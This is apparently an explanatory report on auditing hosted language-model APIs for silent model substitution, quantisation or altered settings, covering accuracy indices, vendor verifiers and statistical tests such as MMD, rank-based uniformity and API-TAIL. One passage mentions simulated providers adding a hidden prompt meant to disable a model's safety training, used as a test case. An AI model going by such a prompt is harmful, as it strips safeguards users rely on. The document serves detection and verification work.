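| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, that ignored the caller's setting for reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. Azure was therefore serving the right weights even though its median score was four problems below that of the best hosts. CompactifAI sold heavily compressed versions of open models, and Willison thought the compression helped to explain its score. The company advertised the compression openly and claimed that its models kept their original accuracy.

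A year later, the company turned the exercise into a regular measurement, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched with three open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* sets out the three tests:

| Test set | What it tests | Questions | Repeats | Answers per endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling software tools correctly | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
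| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning across documents of about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 10 | 250 |

As a baseline, Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own machines, at the highest precision recommended for the model, and publishes the settings. It divides an endpoint's average score on each test by the baseline's and averages the three ratios with equal weight, so an endpoint that matches the baseline gets 100 per cent. At the launch, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22 per cent on the tool-calling test against the baseline's 37, a ratio of 59 per cent. If such an endpoint matched the baseline on the other two tests, its index would be about 86 per cent.

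Artificial Analysis calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each index value from the variation between repeats at both the endpoint and the baseline. Because the questions stay fixed, the interval includes rerun error but not the error from sampling questions, which is appropriate for comparing two deployments. If the standard deviation between repeats is one point, the interval for one average narrows from about ±2.5 points after three repeats to about ±0.7 after ten.

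An endpoint counts as significantly different if its interval excludes 100 per cent. If 15 endpoints all matched the baseline, this rule would still produce about three false alarms in every four rounds of testing.

The next table combines Artificial Analysis' results for gpt-oss-120b from August 2026 (*gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*) and November (*gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*).

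| Provider | August (version 1.0) | November (version 1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| Baseten | no result | 100% |
| Crusoe | not listed | 100% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% |
| DeepInfra (standard) | 97% | 98% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 98% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Parasail | 98% | 97% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
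| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Together AI | not listed | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |

Of the 12 providers with results in both months, 11 scored one to six points higher in the second. Some may have improved their service, but all the scores in a round share one baseline, and the test version changed between the two rounds, which could have raised most of the scores together. Comparing endpoints within one round is therefore safer than following one endpoint from round to round.

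Scores also differed between companies hosting other models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* gave index values for 11 endpoints. Eight were between 97 and 100 per cent, followed by Baseten at 93, Scaleway at 75 and DeepInfra at 73. DeepInfra and Nebius both labelled their endpoints FP4, meaning they store weights as four-bit numbers, yet Nebius scored 100. Four-bit storage therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy on these tests, and the label alone cannot explain DeepInfra's score. At the launch, Artificial Analysis had found that limits on output length were cutting off GLM-5.2's reasoning, and that the endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the baseline or less on HLE-250.

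For the index, Artificial Analysis tests each service as sold, using the longest output and largest context window the endpoint supports, so a provider with tight limits loses points even if it serves the right weights. To check the weights, a verifier can rerun the test on her own copy with the same limits. If her copy's score drops to the endpoint's level, the limits are enough to explain the gap. Otherwise, she has to look for another cause, such as a software fault, coarser rounding or different weights. Answer length is a quick clue, since the lowest-scoring endpoints in the launch results produced about half as many output tokens as the baseline.

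The cause of a low score may matter less to customers choosing a host than the score itself. One Artificial Analysis chart of costs and speeds for GLM-5.3-Flash includes only endpoints with an index of at least 90 per cent. That threshold would exclude Google Vertex and Together AI in the November results for gpt-oss-120b. Those results are not evidence that either company serves another model. Similar gaps are harder to explain by settings at shadow APIs, which are resellers that do not disclose where their answers come from.

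### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across providers and offers an open-source test of tool calling. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot expanded from this test when it released Kimi K2.6. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces the recommended settings when the model reasons before answering. But Moonshot also found harder-to-explain differences between its service and other hosts.

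The verifier has six parts, which Moonshot calls benchmarks. An endpoint has to pass the first, the parameter check, before the other tests begin.

| Test | Faults it is meant to find | Score of Moonshot's own service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench | Broken handling of pictures (a five-minute check) | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing pictures for the model | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025, average of 32 runs | Memory faults and rounding errors that appear in long answers | 98.4% |
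| K2VV ToolCall | Wrong decisions to call a tool, badly formed calls | Serves as the standard |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks | Not given |

AIME 2025 does not distinguish strong models well, since several score close to 100 per cent. Moonshot uses it because it produces long answers, of up to 98,304 tokens, and some faults do not appear in short ones.

The tool-calling test measures how closely an endpoint's decisions to call a tool or answer directly match those in Moonshot's recorded outputs for the same requests. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, Moonshot's service calls a tool on 400, another host calls one on 380, and both call one on 340. The host's precision, the share of its calls that Moonshot's service also made, is 340/380, or 89 per cent. Its recall, the share of Moonshot's calls that it reproduced, is 340/400, or 85 per cent. The F1 score combines them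 as 2 × 340/(380 + 400), which is 87 per cent.

The totals of 400 and 380 are close, but the two services made different decisions on 100 requests. Some disagreement is normal, because a model can decide a borderline request differently from one run to the next. A second run of Moonshot's own service would also score below 100 per cent against the first, and that score is the fair standard for other hosts. The test also checks whether tool calls follow the required data format.

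Moonshot estimates that the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. It has published everything except the SWE-Bench test and has promised a public leaderboard of providers. Independent results are useful because Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, and its 2025 announcement promoted its own service as better at tool calling. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists index values for ten endpoints in October 2026, from 93 per cent at Databricks to 102 per cent at Parasail, with Moonshot's own at 100 per cent. By that measure, Kimi K3's hosts differed much less from each other than those of gpt-oss-120b or GLM-5.2.

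### When the questions are public

Anyone can download the questions in GPQA or AIME 2025, so a substitute model may have been trained on them. Suppose the claimed model scores 80 per cent on a public test and the substitute would score 65 per cent on questions it had never seen. If the substitute has memorised the answers to 43 per cent of the test, it scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.65, or about 80 per cent. The claimed model may also have memorised some answers. That would make its published score a poor measure of its ability but would not affect the identity check, because an endpoint running the claimed model uses the same weights, with the same memorised answers.

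A provider that recognises public benchmark questions could also return stored answers, or send those questions to the claimed model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Private questions make both problems less likely. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks several test sets as private, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and hallucination that also has a public set. A customer cannot run a private test, so she has to rely on the company that owns it. The questions also become less private with use, because the provider of each tested endpoint receives them and can keep a copy.

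She can instead write new versions of public questions, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. The new versions have no published score, so she has to run them on a reference too. Suppose the endpoint and the reference both score 80 per cent on 500 public questions, but on 500 rewritten ones the reference scores 79 per cent and the endpoint 66 per cent. The endpoint's score fell by 13 points more than the reference's, a difference of over three standard errors. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, and so would a provider that recognised the public questions.

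## Comparing outputs statistically with a trusted copy

A benchmark records only whether each answer is right. Two models that both solve 80 per cent of a set of programming problems get the same score, even if one writes long programs full of comments and the other writes short ones. Anyone who read ten answers from each would see the difference. A verifier with a trusted copy of the claimed model can use the full text of the answers. She sends the same prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

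The test compares the output distributions of the served model and a trusted copy. For any prompt, a model and its sampling settings give every possible answer a probability, and each answer received is one random draw. Many benchmark runs hide differences between distributions because the tester sets the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely next token every time. If the claimed model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the served model gives it 55, both will always answer "yes" at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the served model would answer something else 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) make this objection to benchmark audits in *Model Equality Testing*, since users often sample at higher temperatures. They also object that short-answer questions cover little of what people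 ask models to write.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' method starts with a set of prompts, ideally taken from the user's own work. The verifier collects N answers from the reference and N from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings and maximum length. In most of their experiments, they used 25 prompts, each a 100-character extract from Wikipedia with an instruction to continue the paragraph. They collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per answer.

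Next, the verifier needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = the number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

She pads short answers to a common length with a special symbol, and gives any pair of answers to different prompts a score of zero. If the endpoint returns plain text, or the two models have different tokenizers, she compares characters instead of tokens.

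From these scores she calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions. It is the average similarity of two reference answers, plus the average similarity of two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If both sides have the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value and the distance is zero. If answers from the same side resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other side, the distance is positive. With reference answers p and endpoint answers q, the estimate is

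M = [Σ k(p, p′) + Σ k(q, q′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(p, q) / N²

The first two sums cover ordered pairs of different answers, as in the standard unbiased estimator given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026). The last sum covers all N² pairs with one answer from each side.

The verifier then uses a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce an M this large. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are interchangeable. So she pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups of N and recalculates M, repeating this many times. Her p-value is the share of splits in which M is at least as large as the one she observed, and she rejects the null hypothesis if p is below a limit such as 0.05.

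### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt and every answer has two tokens. The reference answers AB twice, and the endpoint answers AC twice.

Two copies of AB match at both positions, so each pair of them scores 2. The reference side has two ordered pairs, so its scores add up to 4, and the endpoint side's scores also add up to 4. The first term of M is therefore (4 + 4)/(2 × 1) = 4. Each of the four pairs across the two sides matches only at the A and scores 1, so these scores add up to 4 and the second term is 2 × 4/4 = 2. This gives M = 4 − 2 = 2.

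There are six ways to deal four answers into two labelled groups of two:

| First group | Second group | Number of splits | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB, AB | AC, AC | 1 | 2 |
| AC, AC | AB, AB | 1 | 2 |
| AB, AC | AB, AC | 4 | −1 |

Two of the six splits reach the observed value, so p = 1/3. The two sides never gave the same answer, but with so few answers the verifier cannot rule out chance. If the pattern continues with three answers a side, there are 20 splits and p = 2/20, or 0.1. With four a side, there are 70 splits and p = 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below 0.05. The distance M is 2 each time, so the extra answers alone make chance a less likely explanation.

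With 250 answers on each side, there are too many possible splits to list, so the verifier uses a random sample of them. If she can sample the reference freely, she can instead draw both groups from it, perhaps 1,000 times, and see how large M gets by chance. Gao and colleagues used this second method for their main results and found that shuffling gave similar statistical power.

### Why count matching positions

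Given enough answers, a kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others will detect any difference between two distributions. But the Wikipedia task has more than 10²⁵⁶ possible combinations of prompt and 50-token answer, so a verifier with a few hundred answers may never see the same one twice. Gao and colleagues found that this exact-match kernel detected a model with four-bit weights in 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 93 per cent for the Hamming kernel on the same mix of languages. Exact matching is more practical when there are few possible answers, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tool an agent picks from a fixed list.

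The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" with equal probability. Both begin with "yes" half the time and end with "safe" half the time, so the distance between them is zero, and collecting more answers won't help the verifier tell them apart. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found that the changes providers are likely to make usually alter the frequencies at individual positions.

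### How well the test detects known changes

To measure power, Gao and colleagues compared released weights with versions they had altered themselves. Some had weights rounded to fewer bits (quantisation), and others added a watermark to the text. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the median power was 77.4 per cent. It varied widely between models, as this selection shows (8B means eight billion weights):

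| Model | Watermark | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit weights | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 9B, the test flagged a copy with eight-bit weights no more often than an unaltered one. In one comparison, switching the prompts from English extracts to French ones raised the test's power against four-bit weights from 49 to 100 per cent.

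The Hamming kernel test also had low power to detect 16-bit weights when the reference used 32 bits. Other tests reached full power on this comparison with enough answers, so the outputs do differ, but the Hamming kernel is barely sensitive to the differences. Few customers would mind being served the 16-bit version, since 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for serving a model.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia extracts.

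The test usually detected when the model had been replaced with a different one. In tests on 13 models, with outputs compared character by character, power was 100 per cent for every replacement that involved a model from outside the Llama family, but lower within the family. With Llama 3.1 8B as the claimed model, the test detected Llama 3 8B 76 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 75 per cent of the time. A dishonest provider would be more likely to charge for the 70B model and serve the 8B one, which the test detected only 53 per cent of the time. Power differs between the two directions, even though the distance is the same, because the threshold depends on how much the claimed model's own answers vary.

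The test is more likely to detect a difference when it compares more answers. With answers again compared by character, its power to detect a four-bit copy of Llama 3 8B rose from 38 per cent with 250 answers from each model to 100 per cent with 1,250. For an eight-bit copy, it rose from 30 to 96 per cent. Gao and colleagues estimated that auditing a commercial endpoint with the larger sample would still cost less than $5.

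### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had released. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so they compared each endpoint with both and counted a rejection only if its outputs differed significantly from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, ran each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least five of the ten runs ended in rejection. For the 8B models, they added programming and chat prompts to the Wikipedia task and lowered the false-alarm rate for each task to allow for the extra tests.

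The next table gives the share of runs that rejected. The last two rows are altered copies that Gao and colleagues ran themselves.

| Provider | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Groq | 1% | 75% | 0% | 59% |
| Fireworks | 0% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Replicate | 2% | not tested | 48% | not tested |
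| Azure | 2% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Deepinfra | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Together | 1% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Anyscale | 2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Local copy, four-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local copy, eight-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |

Eleven endpoints failed. Amazon's Llama 3 70B failed narrowly and Replicate's narrowly passed, so the boundary between them means little. The last row is a warning about the passes, because an endpoint serving Llama 3 8B with eight-bit weights would have looked the same as a faithful one. Together had disclosed that it quantised models, and all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded Together. The paper declares this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.)

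The trusted copy also had to receive the same prompts as the providers' models. The standard software for running Llama 3.1 added the current date to every prompt, but the token counts that the providers reported didn't match a prompt with a date in it. They matched the older Llama 3 template, so Gao and colleagues used that for their own copies. With the standard template, they might have rejected endpoints that were serving the right model because of the added date.

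MMD is a distance, so it also measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is from Llama 3 8B. Some other endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been. Gao and colleagues compute the distance with a kernel that gives identical answers a similarity of 1. On that scale, 0.03 means that an endpoint answer and a reference answer agree, on average, at about 1.5 fewer positions in every 100 than two answers from the same source.

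A large distance does not necessarily mean that Perplexity had swapped the model, because the test used by Gao and colleagues also detects a temperature of 0.5 in place of 1 almost every time. Perplexity's answers to one prompt about a book of interviews kept giving the same publisher and year, while Meta's weights produced several versions. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that Perplexity's answers varied less, which a lower temperature would cause. But Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B also solved only 6 per cent of the programming tasks, against 67 per cent for the 32-bit weights, and a lower temperature alone would not normally reduce the score that much.

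All nine companies have had time to change their services since 2024, so the table says nothing about what they serve now.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts repeatedly, and few real users ask for ten continuations of one Wikipedia extract. A provider that noticed the pattern could send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and works with ordinary questions. The questions used in the paper came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

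The verifier has only one answer to each prompt from the model being tested, so she generates many more, typically 100 per prompt, on her own copy of the claimed model. She then scores all 101 answers with that copy. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability, and she notes the rank of the token that appears there. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 10 scores (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 2.30)/4, or about 0.75. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores 0. Zhu and colleagues tried five scoring rules, and this one separated models best.

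For each prompt, the verifier then calculates r, the share of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's, breaking ties at random. If 80 of the 100 local answers score lower and none ties, r = 0.8. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Over many prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the endpoint often produces words that are unlikely under the claimed model. A cluster near 0 would mean that it produces the most likely words too often, as it would at a lower temperature.

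To test for evenness, the verifier sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would fall if the values were evenly spaced. With four prompts, those positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the values match them exactly, ω² is 1/48, or about 0.02. If the values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, ω² is 0.62. An honest endpoint would produce an ω² above about 0.45 only one time in 20, so the verifier would reject this endpoint.

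Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test using 100 endpoint answers. They simulated providers that replaced between 0% and 100% of the answers with an altered model's, and averaged each test's power over that range. An average of 1 would mean that the test always detected the change, while 0.05 would be no better than the false-alarm rate.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
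| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, four-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, four-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, four-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, eight-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, eight-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, eight-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test detected eight-bit weights well. The rank-based test did better when the provider added a hidden prompt meant to disable the model's safety training, averaging 0.86 to 0.90 compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the MMD test. It also did better in comparisons between entirely different models. On programming questions, however, the MMD test scored slightly higher for the four-bit Gemma, at 0.17 compared with 0.14.

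The budget favored the rank-based test. The MMD test had only ten prompts with ten answers each, while Gao and colleagues had used 25 prompts and found that power grows with the number of prompts. The rank-based test also used 10,000 local answers. These advantages alone don't explain its results, because Zhu and colleagues gave the same answers and scores to a third test, which pooled the scores from all prompts and had lower power throughout. Ranking each answer only against others to the same prompt probably helps because some prompts lead to more unusual wording than others.

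Zhu and colleagues then tried both tests on live services. For comparison, they tested the same models on another type of graphics chip in their own laboratory. The table gives the share of runs in which a test rejected.

| Model | Where it ran | Rank-based test | MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Own laboratory | 9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Novita | 99% | 100% |
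| Mistral 7B | Own laboratory | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Own laboratory | 6% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Nebius | 31% | 43% |

They counted a rejection rate above 50 per cent as a real difference. Nebius's Gemma passes by that rule, though both tests rejected it about five times as often as the laboratory copy.

The two tests gave sharply different results only for Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues found that its service left out the space at the start of each answer. This moves every later character up one place, so the Hamming kernel finds few matches between two answers that read identically. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell from 100 to 21 per cent. A kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, would be little affected by the shift. But when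 Gao and colleagues tried one, it detected four-bit weights in Llama 3 8B only 15 per cent of the time.

The rank-based test needs the claimed model's token probabilities for text that the endpoint wrote. In practice this requires the weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Model Equality Testing needs only samples, so a verifier can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Unlike the stricter checks described in *DiFR* (2025), neither test requires the two sides to share a random seed, but both need a known temperature above zero. *KBF* (2026), a study of resellers, left both tests out of its experiments because of this temperature requirement and because rounding and low-level chip software can shift the results.

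Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could send the genuine model the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

### What a rejection means

Either test can reject because of coarser weights, a different temperature, a hidden prompt, a missing space or another model, and the p-value doesn't show which. To narrow down the explanations, the verifier can reproduce the likely causes on her own copy. If the endpoint's answers differ from those of the full-precision weights but not from those of a four-bit copy, four-bit rounding is enough to explain the result, though something else could produce similar text. She can test a lower temperature or an added system prompt the same way. With a closed model, she can vary the prompt and the settings but not the precision.

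Some differences will not matter to her. The next table shows what share of 20 programming tasks versions of Llama 3.1 8B solved in Gao and colleagues' study, and how often the audit rejected them on those tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved | Runs that rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local copy, 32-bit | 67% | 10% |
| Local copy, 16-bit | 39% | 2% |
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Fireworks | 68% | 100% |
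| Together | 66% | 27% |
| Amazon | 52% | 100% |
| Groq | 26% | 98% |

The audit rejected Fireworks every time, even though its version produced no fewer working programs than the trusted copy. Groq's version produced fewer than half as many. Across all pairs of versions, the distance between outputs accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap, and it did not show which version was better. Gao and colleagues suggest inspecting the answers by hand when the distance is large, particularly for tasks that no program can mark.

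The audit accepted the 16-bit copy as faithful by definition, but that copy solved far fewer tasks than the 32-bit copy. Rounding to 16 bits rarely lowers performance that much, so something else in the local set-up may have differed. An endpoint that behaved like the 16-bit copy would pass the audit despite its poor performance.

With larger samples, tests more often reject because of differences that don't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) found that even writing the statistician Fisher's name with or without dots changes a model's answers enough for a test to reject, given enough answers. One remedy is a composite null hypothesis that covers every variation the user would accept. But both tests in *API-TAIL* (2026) lost all power to detect a provider replacing a tenth of its answers once the null covered 16 or more honest configurations.

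Another approach is to decide in advance how large a distance would matter. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the distance is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, so rejecting it is evidence that the distance is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for MMD. A customer who would accept eight-bit weights could set her tolerance to the measured distance between an eight-bit copy and the full-precision one. A researcher repeating a published experiment might set a much smaller tolerance, because a shift in wording that doesn't affect whether generated programs work could still change the result of a study of how models write.

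## Detecting a provider that replaces only some requests

The distribution tests described so far work best when an endpoint answers every request with the same model. A provider could instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the claimed one. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, this cuts the provider's running costs by 9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for full substitution, but it is harder to detect because only ten answers in every hundred are substituted.

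Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe such an endpoint as a mixture. Let P be the distribution of the claimed model's answers, R the distribution of the substitute's answers, and r the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer receives answers from

Q = (1 − r)P + rR

An honest endpoint has r = 0, and full substitution is r = 1.

When a provider replaces a fraction r of requests, any difference in averages shrinks to r times its full size. If the substitute scores 15 points below the claimed model on a benchmark, an endpoint that uses it for a tenth of requests scores only 1.5 points below. If the claimed model scores 80 per cent, the sample-size formula for benchmarks gives about 56 fresh questions to detect the 15-point gap and about 5,600 to detect the 1.5-point gap.

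Tests that compare whole answers also lose power when a provider replaces only some requests. Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, each mixed with its eight-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected it only about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. An eight-bit copy is very similar to the original, so other substitutes should be easier to detect, but any test will miss a substitute that answers none of its queries.

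### A ceiling on power

Suppose the verifier sends N requests, and the provider decides independently for each one whether to substitute. The probability that every request goes to the claimed model is (1 − r)^N. In that case her answers are exactly what an honest endpoint would have sent, so a test with false-alarm rate a flags them with probability a. In all other cases, the best a test can do is flag with certainty. Therefore

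power ≤ (1 − r)^N × a + [1 − (1 − r)^N] × 1 = 1 − (1 − r)^N (1 − a)

For r = 1 per cent, N = 200 and a = 5 per cent, (1 − r)^N is 0.134, and the ceiling is 1 − 0.134 × 0.95, or 87 per cent. The next table gives the ceiling for other cases with the same false-alarm rate.

| Share replaced | 50 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| 1% | 43% | 87% | 98% |
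| 5% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the provider chooses a model separately for each request. If it instead chooses once per session, N is the number of sessions. A verifier who sends all 200 requests in one session, to a provider that replaces the model in a tenth of sessions, has at most a 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent, chance of detection. Spreading the same requests over many sessions would raise this limit.

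### Why real tests fall short of it

The verifier could reach the ceiling only if she could recognise every substituted answer from that answer alone. But both models will answer that Paris is the capital of France, and an answer that either could have written gives her almost no evidence of which one did.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) measures this overlap with "tells", which are answers whose strangeness score under the claimed model exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose 5 per cent of the claimed model's answers and 35 per cent of the substitute's are tells. If the substitute writes a tenth of the answers, the endpoint's tell rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35, or 8 per cent. Among 200 answers, the verifier expects 10 tells from an honest endpoint and 16 from this one. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, she can flag the endpoint only at 16 or more tells,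 so she detects the substitution about 54 per cent of the time. The ceiling for the same share and number of requests is over 99.9 per cent.

The overlap also determines how quickly the cost rises as r falls. If the claimed model almost never produces a tell, a single one is enough for an alarm. The number of requests needed to see at least one with probability 1 − δ is then about

N = ln(1/δ) / (rq)

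where q is the substitute's tell rate. With q = 50 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, this comes to 60 requests for r = 10 per cent and 600 for r = 1 per cent. If honest answers also contain tells, the verifier has to detect an excess of about Nr(q − α) over chance variation of about √(Nα(1 − α)), where α is the claimed model's tell rate. N then grows with 1/r², so a share ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many requests.

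To rely on tells, answers that point to a substitute model, the verifier has to establish that the claimed model almost never produces them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, even if none of the claimed model's reference answers is a tell, 1,000 of them can support an audit of at most 16 requests at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and 10,000 can support at most 166.

Some pairs of models overlap more than others. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated mixtures using models whose weights are not public. They chose 25 questions that the claimed model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed, then compared sets of up to 125 answers by the share that were correct. The table shows how often they flagged each mixture.

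| Claimed model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

A provider that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, would nearly always have passed the audit. Wu and colleagues consider even these figures optimistic, because they chose the questions using the same recorded answers they later mixed in. They warn that passing their audit does not rule out substitution.

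### API-TAIL and the composite null

The calculations above also depend on the verifier knowing how the claimed model behaves at this host. Honest hosts choose their own temperature. They may also cut off the least likely words, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, often without documenting it. The verifier therefore needs a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of honest configurations. Making it wide enough for every honest host reduces the test's statistical power.

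In October 2026 the company TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL*, a test for this problem. It relies on the fact that a legitimate setting tends to shift all the answers in a batch together, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that are very unusual for the claimed model. The verifier needs the claimed model's weights to score the answers, but needs only text from the endpoint.

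She begins by measuring how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For each answer, she calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that position. An answer with z = 0 is as surprising as the model's own answers are on average.

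Suppose that at each position in a 30-token answer, the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. On average, it writes three of the unlikely tokens, and an answer with three has z = 0. Each extra unlikely token raises z by about 0.61, so an answer with eight has z = 3.04. The claimed model would write eight or more unlikely tokens in only about eight of every 1,000 answers.

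An honest host that runs the model at a higher temperature will produce unlikely tokens more often in every answer, and all the scores will rise. In the second step, the verifier removes this shift by recalculating the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeping the temperature at which they add up closest to zero. She doesn't have to know or trust the host's stated temperature, and the fitted value can also correct for part of the effect of other settings.

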